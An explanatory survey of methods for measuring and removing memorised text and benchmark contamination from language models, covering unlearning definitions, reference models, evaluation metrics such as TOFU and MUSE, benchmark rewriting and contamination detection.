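# Methods for removing memorised or contaminated content from language models

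## What memorised and contaminated content is, and what it means to remove it

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. Most of what training stores in the weights is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but some of it is specific to single documents. Memorised content is training text, or a fact, that a model can reproduce because that particular item was in its training data, rather than by generalising from other material. Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Benchmark contamination is the presence of these questions, or close variants of them, in a model's training data, which raises the model's score above what its ability warrants.

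Authors, people whose personal details appear on web pages, and anyone who relies on test scores may want such content removed from a trained model. Models have no equivalent of deleting a record from a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in the weights and erase it.

### How training on a passage leads a model to repeat it

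A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) uses the example phrase "The dog barked at the". If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "cat" with logit 4, "chair" with 2 and "moon" with 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

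Training uses the same probabilities. At each step, the training program takes a stretch of real text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which pushes the logit of the actual token up and all the other logits down. If "The dog barked at the moon" appears in the training text often enough to raise the logit of "moon" from 1 to 6, the token's probability rises from 4% to 87%, even if the other two logits stay the same.

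A model can reliably reproduce a long passage only if it gives each token a very high probability, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 80%, the model produces the passage about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% each, it does so in about 60% of attempts. Lemley and Cooper therefore describe memorisation as a sharply peaked distribution and compare it to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time.

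### A book, a biography and a test question

Meta's openly downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B, given only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", continues word for word with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. Lemley and Cooper report that the model generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book from a short snippet of that opening. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote plausible prose of its own, though it named characters the prompt had not mentioned. Memorisation therefore varies between items within a single model, and a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent, since another prompt might have drawn it out. Books can also be extracted from commercial models behind an interface. *Extracting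 books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports obtaining four whole books near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The best evidence on memorised personal details comes from a controlled experiment in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in that one model's training data also contained inserted texts, each repeated up to 256 times. The inserted texts included template biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthplace, birthday, university, email address and hobby. Sixteen copies of a biography were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the most surrounding information. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt gave only the name. The risk to a real person would therefore depend on how much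 an attacker already knew.

The effect on test scores can be larger still. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7B, meaning they trained it further on a smaller dataset. This dataset mixed general instructions with questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each leaked question appeared three times. The resulting model answered 97.6% of the leaked questions correctly, compared with 28.7% for a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without them. Wei and colleagues found that even a single appearance during the original training raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

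### Exact, semantic and domain-level contamination

Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels of contamination. Contamination is exact when the training data contains copies of the test questions, semantic when it contains paraphrases of them, and domain-level when it contains other questions from the same source, such as the other half of the benchmark. They measured each level on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. The figures below are Mistral's accuracy without and with the contamination.

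| Training data contained | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the test questions | 28.7% → 97.6% | 45.1% → 89.2% |
| Paraphrases of them | 24.9% → 97.1% | 43.4% → 87.5% |
| Other questions from the benchmark | 26.9% → 86.1% | 40.6% → 47.5% |

Paraphrases distorted results about as much as exact copies did. Other questions from the same benchmark had a very large effect on TruthfulQA but little on MMLU, probably because TruthfulQA's questions share a recognisable trick, while MMLU's cover unrelated subjects.

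A semantic duplicate need not be a paraphrase of the test item. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count any training item that would teach a model enough to solve the test item. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, contained a function that does the same job in a different way, with almost no wording in common. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy stayed about the same on a related benchmark,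 but that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance there.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that paraphrased MMLU questions scattered through the original training did not help their models answer the originals, and that contamination mostly did not help with unseen questions from the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues had concentrated the duplicates in a final round of fine-tuning and supplied worked reasoning with them, whereas Wei and colleagues mixed a small number of items without reasoning into 100 billion tokens or more. How far the effect of contamination extends beyond the leaked items seems to depend on when and how those items appear in training.

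It is debatable whether domain-level exposure should count as contamination, since practice on half a benchmark may teach a model something real about that type of question. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) deliberately trains its "uncontaminated" model on the half of the benchmark without the leaked questions, so that a comparison isolates the effect of those questions. That model is contaminated by the definitions of Chai and colleagues. Whether a removal counts as successful therefore depends on what the comparison model was trained on.

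### Removal as a counterfactual

Most technical definitions of removal distinguish a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, from a retain set, whose influence should stay. The retain set is normally the rest of the training data. By these definitions, removal succeeds when the repaired model behaves like one trained on the retain set alone.

The same comparison gives a measure of memorisation for a single item, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, adopt. For a training example x with label y,

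memorisation of x = Pr[a model trained on all the data answers y] − Pr[a model trained on all the data except x answers y].

The score uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so the same dataset yields a slightly different model each time. Suppose someone labelled a photograph of a cat "chair". A model trained with that photograph may well answer "chair", while one trained without it would not, so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary photograph labelled "cat", both models answer correctly, so the score is close to 0 and there is almost nothing to remove.

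*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the general requirement that the distribution over possible models produced by repair must be within a tolerance τ of the distribution produced by retraining. Exact removal requires the two distributions to be identical. The distance between them may compare the models' weights or only their behaviour on a range of prompts. A common version of the requirement comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of data protection. For any set of possible models, the chance that repair produces one of them must be at most exp(ε) times the chance under retraining, plus δ, and the same must hold with repair and retraining swapped. Small values of ε and δ make the two procedures hard to tell apart.

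On this definition, a correctly repaired model may still answer questions about the forget set, because the same fact may appear in the retain set or the model may infer it from related material. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star. The remaining data has many circles but few stars, so a retrained model still classifies the two circles correctly but gets the star wrong. The definition can also require a model to lose a useful skill. Yoon and colleagues argue that if a developer trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces without permission, and its skill at mathematics came from them, true removal must take away the skill as well as the traces.

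Retraining on the retain set would satisfy the definition directly, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues describe it as often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. The expense also recurs, because thousands of people might each request deletion, and even if a developer handles the requests in batches, every batch needs a new training run. Yoon and colleagues note that the original training pipeline, or the record of which data went into it, may no longer be available. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that outside auditors usually cannot obtain proprietary training data. Researchers therefore work with a reference model, either a model trained without the unwanted data or the nearest available substitute.

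### Removing data and suppressing a topic

Much of the literature uses "unlearning" for a different aim, making a model incapable of something or unwilling to discuss it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for reversing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. They use "unlearning" for treating those examples as a sample of some concept or behaviour and aiming for a model that never trained on any instance of it. If the model did not memorise any of the examples in the forget set, untraining leaves it as it is, because retraining without them would have changed almost nothing, but unlearning the concept behind them would require a large change. They class deletion requests from individuals and the removal of specific copyrighted passages as untraining, and the removal of dangerous knowledge or of an artist's style as unlearning.

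Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction but use different terms. They reserve "machine unlearning" for the data-based aim that Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and want other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for the rest.

If the harm lies in disclosure, as with a private telephone number, a model that reliably declines to answer has largely solved the problem. Suppression may even protect the owner better than removal, since a retrained model could still reproduce a number that appears on some other page. Yoon and colleagues consider this objection to removal and reply that a refusal can leave the information in the weights, where rephrased prompts or a little further training may recover it. Suppression does not work for a leaked test question, because the aim is to obtain the score the model would have had without the leak, and a model that refuses or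 deliberately errs earns a score as misleading as the inflated one. In cases of semantic contamination, the forget set has to include paraphrases of the question, since deleting the influence of the exact copies achieves little if the paraphrases remain.

### Correcting outputs and updating weights

Sun and colleagues divide the available repairs into two types. Output correction changes a model's predictions at inference time without changing its weights. A parameter update changes the weights so that the model no longer produces the unwanted content.

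The choice of method depends partly on access. Someone who can only send prompts can reword a question, or collect many answers and adjust the result. Someone with open weights can also correct outputs by altering the model's internal signals as it runs, or update its parameters. A developer with access to the training data and training process can divide the data in advance so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected part, but Qiu and colleagues note that this can't be done for a model that is already trained.

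Yoon and colleagues regard output correction as an external filter, not as removal, because the learned information stays in the weights. That may not matter for evaluation, where correcting the outputs is enough to get an accurate score, but it matters a great deal to a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the correction out.

An invented four-option question shows what both families aim at. The correct answer is B.

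| Option | Reference model | Contaminated model | After crude suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 33% |
| B | 40% | 94% | 1% |
| C | 30% | 3% | 33% |
| D | 10% | 1% | 33% |

The reference and contaminated models both favour B, so a count of correct answers shows no difference between them, but KL divergence does. It measures how far a distribution q lies from a distribution p by summing p × ln(p/q) over the options, and equals zero when the two are identical. With the reference model as p, the contaminated model scores 1.04. The model in the last column, whose repair only drove the probability of the correct answer towards zero, scores 1.23, so it lies further from the reference than the contaminated model does. The order of the two distributions matters. With the contaminated model as p and the reference as q, the divergence would be 0.66 instead of 1.04.

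Ordinary training on this question would use a hard label, with 100% on B, and would make the contamination worse. A soft target uses a full probability distribution as the label, ideally the reference model's 20, 40, 30 and 10%. Sun and colleagues construct one from the contaminated model's output. They multiply the probability of the correct answer by a factor α, the ratio of its uncontaminated to its contaminated probability, and scale up the other options in proportion until the total is 100%. In the example, α is 0.40/0.94, or about 0.43, so B falls to 40% and the other three options grow tenfold. The result matches the reference exactly, but only because the invented numbers keep the wrong options in the same proportions in both models. The corrected distribution can replace the model's output directly or serve as the target for a parameter update. In practice α is unknown, because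 computing it requires the uncontaminated model, which is unavailable.

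## Choosing a reference model and a measure

Without the uncontaminated model, nobody can check directly whether a repair has worked. An evaluator needs a reference model in its place, and a measure of how much the repaired model differs from that reference. The evaluator chooses both before the repair. Many methods train the model towards the reference, so the reference's faults carry over into the result. The same repair can also look like a success by one measure and a failure by another.

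### Possible references

A model retrained without the unwanted data is the best reference, and it is practical to train one if researchers add that data themselves. In *MUSE*, a suite of tests for removing news articles and books, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has never seen the texts. They fine-tune one copy on both the forget and retain sets to produce the contaminated model, and another on the retain set alone to produce the reference. For the news articles, they use Llama 2 7B, which Meta released before the BBC published the articles. The comparison is clean, but the texts are added in a short final round of training, and content from a model's original training may be harder to remove.

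Because retraining twice gives two different models, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the ideal reference as the whole distribution of retrained models. Sun, Zhan and Gales approximate it by training five uncontaminated models with different random seeds and averaging their output probabilities. Each of the five would differ somewhat from that average, so even a perfect repair may not score exactly zero. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which Maini, Feng and colleagues consider infeasible for large language models (*TOFU*, 2024).

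If retraining costs too much, the nearest substitute is the base model that the developer fine-tuned, or an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). The base model is suitable only if the leak happened during fine-tuning, and it lacks any legitimate skills that fine-tuning added. Chai and colleagues use the base model to guide their repair. When they deliberately contaminated this reference with up to 30% of the test items, the repaired model's accuracy changed little. An imperfect reference can therefore guide a repair, but it is less suitable for scoring one because its own accuracy may be inflated. For scoring, they used the separate clean model that they had fine-tuned without any benchmark questions.

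Researchers must also decide whether to train the reference model on other questions from the benchmark. When Chai and colleagues contaminated Llama 3 at the domain level, it answered 92.8% of unseen TruthfulQA questions correctly, compared with 45.2% for the clean model. They count the whole 47.6-point gap as contamination. Sun, Zhan and Gales instead use a reference trained on the unleaked half of the benchmark. Such a reference would probably also score far above 45.2% on TruthfulQA, so most of the gain would count as skill rather than contamination.

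Such a reference suits a developer of removal methods, but it is too lenient for comparing a suspect model with competitors that never practised on the benchmark. The choice matters less on MMLU, where similar practice raised Llama 3's accuracy by 12 points. For memorised text, the evaluator must choose between a reference trained without the listed items only and one trained without any example of the concept behind them, which is the sense Triantafillou and colleagues give to "unlearning".

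### Measures for leaked test questions

The simplest measure is accuracy drop, which is the model's accuracy before the repair minus its accuracy afterwards. It needs no reference model, but it therefore gives no indication of how large the drop should be. A repair that made the model answer every question wrongly would achieve the largest drop of all. Accuracy matching compares the repaired model with the reference instead. Chai and colleagues express the result as residual contamination (RC), which they measure on leaked items:

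RC = |accuracy of the reference model − accuracy of the repaired model|.

They pair it with benign utility drop (BUD), which they measure on data that never leaked:

BUD = |accuracy of the contaminated model − accuracy of the repaired model|.

BUD uses the contaminated model as its baseline, so it counts every change as damage, including changes that retraining would also have caused. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that some examples strongly influence a model's predictions on other examples, and that correctly reversing this influence must also harm those predictions.

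The result also depends on which unleaked data the evaluator uses. Chai and colleagues tested models contaminated with MMLU on TruthfulQA, and models contaminated with TruthfulQA on MMLU, and found that their output correction lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 4.1 points. Sun, Zhan and Gales tested the same method on the unleaked half of the benchmark that had leaked, and it lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Sun, Zhan and Gales used smaller models and other benchmarks, which may explain some of the difference. But the unleaked half is still contaminated at the domain level, so some of the lost accuracy may be inflation that the method should remove.

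Accuracy is a total, and two models can reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. Sun, Zhan and Gales therefore compare the models question by question. For question i, let pᵢ be the reference model's distribution over the options, p̂ᵢ the repaired model's distribution, and yᵢ the correct answer. Over N questions,

mean KL divergence = (1/N) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̂ᵢ),

mean probability difference = (1/N) Σᵢ |p̂ᵢ(yᵢ) − pᵢ(yᵢ)|.

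An invented benchmark of ten four-option questions illustrates the difference. The reference model answers questions 1 to 5 correctly and 6 to 10 wrongly, giving 70% probability to the option it picks and 10% to each of the others. The contaminated model answers all ten correctly, with 97% on the right option and 1% on each of the others. Repair A produces a model that is right only on questions 6 to 10. Repair B produces a model that matches the reference except that it gets question 5 wrong. Both repaired models put 70% on the option they pick.

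| | Contaminated model | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 1–10 | 6–10 | 1–4 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy drop | – | 50 points | 60 points |
| RC | 50 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Mean KL divergence | 1.83 | 1.17 | 0.12 |
| Mean probability difference | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Repair A has a perfect RC, although it disagrees with the reference on every question. It is slightly worse than no repair when measured by mean probability difference. Repair B has a worse RC than Repair A but is almost identical to the reference.

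Something similar happens with real models. Sun, Zhan and Gales contaminated a small Llama model with half of MATH-MCQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, then paraphrased the questions and shuffled the answer options. RC fell from 22.1 points to 3.2, so accuracy was almost right, but the model had moved further from the reference. Mean KL divergence rose from 1.03 to 1.26, and the mean probability difference from 0.27 to 0.31.

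Chai and colleagues prove that the performance gap is at most the square root of half the mean KL divergence, so a small divergence guarantees similar performance. The guarantee is weak in practice, because guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires a divergence of 0.005 or less, and the best repair that Sun, Zhan and Gales tested had a divergence of 0.33 on leaked questions. The guarantee also assumes that the model samples its answers from its distribution. If the evaluator instead takes the most probable option, as is usual, a shift from 51% to 49% in the correct option's probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one with almost no change in divergence.

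The per-question measures require access to the model's probabilities. An evaluator who sees only answers can still record which questions a model gets right.

### A study of 20 ways to rewrite a benchmark

Another remedy for a leaked benchmark is to rewrite its questions so that memorised answers no longer help. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 rewriting strategies on five benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). They began with 14 models and kept the 10 for which three detection methods found no contamination on any benchmark.

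They then contaminated each model with each benchmark in two ways. In the mild recipe, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 general instruction examples and trained on the mixture once, to imitate an accidental leak. In the intensive recipe, they trained on the benchmark alone three times, to imitate deliberate cheating.

Their two measures compare lists of right and wrong answers. Let R(M, D) be the list for model M on benchmark D, with 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let H be the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of positions at which two lists differ. If D′ is the rewritten benchmark and M′ is the model after contamination with the original,

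fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D′)),

contamination resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D′), R(M′, D′)).

Fidelity is high if the clean model gets the same questions right before and after they are rewritten. Resistance is high if training on the original questions does not change which rewritten questions the model gets right. An unmodified benchmark has a fidelity of 1 by definition. Replacing a mathematics test with a history test would give high resistance and low fidelity. The table gives average scores on MMLU for five versions of the test.

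| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors added | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| Six edits combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions testing recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light edits left resistance unchanged, and heavier ones raised it but lowered fidelity. No strategy had significantly higher resistance than the unmodified version across all five benchmarks. Sixteen of the strategies keep the meaning of the questions, and some combinations of these helped on MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA but not elsewhere. The other four have a language model write new questions based on the old ones. These beat the unmodified version on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the two benchmarks where Sun, Wang and colleagues tried them, but their fidelity never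 exceeded 0.77.

Results varied greatly between benchmarks. Translation into Chinese raised resistance on RepliQA from 0.709 to 0.966 under mild contamination, with a fidelity of 0.962, but had no effect on GSM8K. The clean models probably failed most RepliQA questions in any language because the subjects are invented, which would make high fidelity easy to achieve.

Fidelity and resistance together limit how well a rewrite can work. Ideally, the contaminated model's results on the rewritten questions would match the clean model's results on the originals. By the triangle inequality, the share of mismatches is at least the difference between 1 − fidelity and 1 − resistance. For the six combined edits on MMLU under mild contamination, this is 0.314 − 0.099, so at least 21.5% of the questions mismatch. Without rewriting, 11.8% do. The heavily edited version is therefore a worse guide to the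 clean model's individual answers than the leaked test.

Sun, Wang and colleagues stress that when fidelity is low, the new questions may test something else and need checking by hand, but they are not necessarily bad. In one case, the six combined edits turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

The resistance scores also depend on the choice of reference. The clean model in this study is the model before any fine-tuning, so the scores under the mild recipe include changes caused by the 20,000 general examples. Chai and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their clean model the same amount of fine-tuning.

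### Measures for memorised text

Memorised text has no fixed set of options, so its measures score the passages and answers a model generates. TOFU, MUSE and RWKU are three widely used test suites. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned models on them. The task is to remove what the models learned about 2, 10 or 20 authors. MUSE uses BBC articles and the Harry Potter books. Its retain set for the books is a fan wiki, so a repaired model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge about them. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets knowledge that existing models already hold about 200 famous people. It supplies only each person's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set to train on.

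**Verbatim overlap.** Lee and colleagues give the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compare its continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "The dog howled at the moon" shares five of its six words with "The dog barked at the moon", so it scores 0.83. They average the scores over all passages to measure verbatim memorisation.

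**Knowledge probes.** A model may lose the wording of a text and keep its facts. Lee and colleagues therefore ask questions about the passages and score the answers with ROUGE-L in the same way. Maini and colleagues add a measure that does not depend on what the model chooses to write. Their truth ratio compares the probabilities of wrong and right answers:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length).

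TOFU's truth ratio divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. Each probability is first raised to the power of 1 over the answer's length in tokens, so that long answers don't score low merely because they are long. For a question about the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes, the right answer is historical fiction and one of the wrong answers is romance. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on average, even if it declines to answer the question.

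Jin and colleagues use 3,268 sentences with a missing word or phrase, 2,879 direct questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts of nine kinds, such as role play and questions asked in reverse.

**Model utility.** Lee and colleagues apply the knowledge probe to the retain set. Maini and colleagues measure answer probability, ROUGE and truth ratio on three sets of questions, which cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. They rescale the nine results so that higher is better, then take the harmonic mean, which falls sharply if even one score is very low. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31. Jin and colleagues test for damage to knowledge related to the target person, using 11,379 questions on subjects linked from that person's Wikipedia page. They test general abilities separately.

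**Privacy leakage.** A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a passage was in the training data, usually from how low the model's loss on it is. Lee and colleagues run such an attack on the forget set and on similar passages that the model never saw. They summarise it with the AUC, here the chance that a random forget-set passage looks less familiar, by the attack's score, than a random unseen one. A value of 0.5 means that the attack cannot tell them apart. The measure is

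privacy leakage = (AUC of repaired model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model.

On the news articles, the AUC was 0.47 for the retrained model and close to 0 for the original, which gives the original a leakage of almost −100%. Leakage is negative when the forget set is still recognisable as training data, and positive when it looks less like training data than text the model was never trained on.

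Maini and colleagues measure **forget quality** by computing the truth ratio for every forget-set question in both the repaired model and the reference, then comparing the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the test detected a difference between the models. For Llama 2 with and without training on the forget set, the value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A high value shows only that the test found no difference, and small differences are harder to detect with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty.

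### Why removing too much is also an error

A model that was not trained on a text can still answer some questions about it and share common words with it by chance, so it scores above zero on these measures. Before Llama 2 was trained on TOFU's invented authors, its answers had a ROUGE score of 0.36. The retrained model in MUSE also scores well above zero on the news articles, as the following percentages show. Gradient ascent is training that raises the loss on the forget set.

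| Model | Verbatim overlap | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |

Plain gradient ascent removed the model's knowledge of the forget set along with all its utility. Its privacy leakage is still close to ideal, probably because the broken model assigns equally low probability to all text. Adding the retain set preserved half the utility and brought knowledge of the forget set close to the retrained level, but it made the forget set so improbable under the model that an attacker could identify it almost perfectly. If the forget set were a patient's records, the attack would reveal that the hospital's model had once contained them. If it were a leaked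 benchmark, removing too much would make the model score below its real ability.

RWKU offers little protection against this error because it has no retrained reference. Jin and colleagues treat lower scores on the forget probes as better, however low they fall. In their membership tests, they want the loss on the target's material to be much higher than the loss on unrelated training data. They do not compare it with the loss on text the model never saw. This suits the aim of suppressing a topic, but a model could pass and still reveal what its developer had removed.

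Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, use the retrained model's memorisation score as a target. They count a score as a success only if it is between 0.3 and 1.5 times that target and utility has not collapsed.

Combined rankings can hide excessive forgetting. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common framework for running unlearning tests, ranks methods on TOFU by the harmonic mean of their forgetting, privacy and utility scores. A variant of gradient ascent scored 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy, which put it last. However, the forgetting score has no upper target, so the retrained model gets just 0.31 on it and 0.58 overall. A method could therefore outrank the retrained model, which it is supposed to imitate, by forgetting more. The privacy score is an unreliable safeguard against this, because membership measures can change sharply after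 a harmless step such as storing the weights at lower precision.

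## Finding the items to remove

Every repair and most of the measures above need a forget set. In an experiment, the researchers know what belongs in it because they planted the unwanted data themselves, but with a real model somebody has to find the items first. How the search is done depends on whether they have the training data, the model's probabilities or only its answers.

### Searching the training data

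Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the text in question. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, used runs of 13 tokens to find passages that the open model OLMo 2 had not seen. They computed

overlap = 13-grams of the passage that occur in the training data ÷ all 13-grams of the passage,

and accepted a passage as unseen only if the result was below 20%. An earlier collection of test passages had used a threshold of 80%.

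Exact matching misses text with small edits, because replacing every thirteenth token can reduce the measured overlap to zero while leaving most of the text intact. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that rephrased benchmark questions often get past n-gram filters. Exact matching also misses translations and semantic duplicates, such as the list-flattening function that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

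Well-known works are hard to find in training data because their text is scattered. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched part of Olmo 3's training data for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches of at least 25 words covered 56% of the song, and matches of five words covered 94%, across at least 147 documents. Lines from the song also appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Overlap can also falsely suggest that a work is in the data. Seven-word matches covered about 20% of a song by The Weeknd in data collected before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

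### Testing whether a model has seen a passage

Membership inference attacks use only the model to test whether a passage was in the training data. A low loss alone is weak evidence, because a cliché has a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Some tests therefore correct for predictability. The zlib test divides the loss by the passage's compressed size. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, since unseen text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities.

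Shi and colleagues compared 18 such tests on OLMo 2, using seen and unseen passages matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests, including Zlib, had an average AUC of 0.68, so a random seen passage looked more familiar than a random unseen one 68% of the time. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42. A test can therefore appear to detect training data when it is only picking up a difference in date or style.

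Weak evidence about single questions adds up over a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of questions needed. Let α be the fraction of the benchmark that leaked. Let e be the difference between the average test scores of leaked and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the leak, with a 5% chance of a false alarm,

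N ≈ (2.486 ÷ (α × e))².

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of about 0.66. The auditor then needs about 57 questions if 50% of the benchmark leaked, 1,400 if 10% did, and 140,000 if 1% did. Few benchmarks are that large, so a report of "no evidence of contamination" may mean only that the test was too weak. The formula is also unreliable for small samples. Shihab and colleagues found that its sample sizes failed in all nine cases that passed their validity checks, and they recommend simulating the planned test instead. They also planted several kinds of leaks and found that verbatim copies left a stronger signal than paraphrases.

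Tests on whole datasets are often wrong in realistic conditions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three such tests on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect data with similar data that the model has definitely not seen. It was right in 28 of 32 trials with closely matched sets, but gave false alarms when the sets differed in style.
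- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write the comparison data, and a benchmark is too small to train that model well.
- CoDeC measures whether other examples from the dataset, placed in the prompt, raise the model's confidence. They usually help with unfamiliar data and may hurt with familiar data. In the same 32 trials, CoDeC gave a positive result every time, although the model had trained on only half of the sets.

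*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea behind CoDeC for models that return only text. The model predicts the next token at each chosen position twice, once with excerpts from similar documents placed before the text and once without. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that went from correct to wrong when the excerpts were added. For a patent in the training data of a small model, the excerpts made 11 predictions wrong and corrected 2, a score of 0.85. For a patent from 2025, they made 1 wrong and corrected 10, a score of 0.09.

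Only about a tenth of positions change, so Lau and colleagues check 16 promising ones in each of 100 documents, which takes 3,200 queries. Across 11 models, the method separated seen from unseen datasets with an average AUC of 0.95. The unseen datasets all dated from after the models' training data, so differences in period may have made them easier to separate. The result applies to a dataset as a whole and does not identify which documents belong in a forget set.

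Later training can make leaked benchmark data harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning after a leak weakened every detection method tested, while the model's score stayed inflated.

### Comparing scores on two benchmarks

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, look for the effect of a leak on the score. They call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on a similar reference benchmark would predict. A direct comparison would be unfair because one of the two may be harder, so the method uses other models to correct for difficulty:

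1. Run about 20 reference models on both benchmarks.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on the reference benchmark.
3. Read off the expected score of the suspect model and subtract it from the measured score.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to estimate the uncertainty.

In their example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

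The choice of reference benchmark determines which leaks ConStat can detect. Rephrased questions expose a model that memorised the exact wording, but exposing one that trained on paraphrases requires new questions of the same kind. With new questions, ConStat detected 60 of 61 deliberately contaminated models. The best membership test detected 43, even after Dekoninck and colleagues had tuned it on clean questions that a real auditor would not have.

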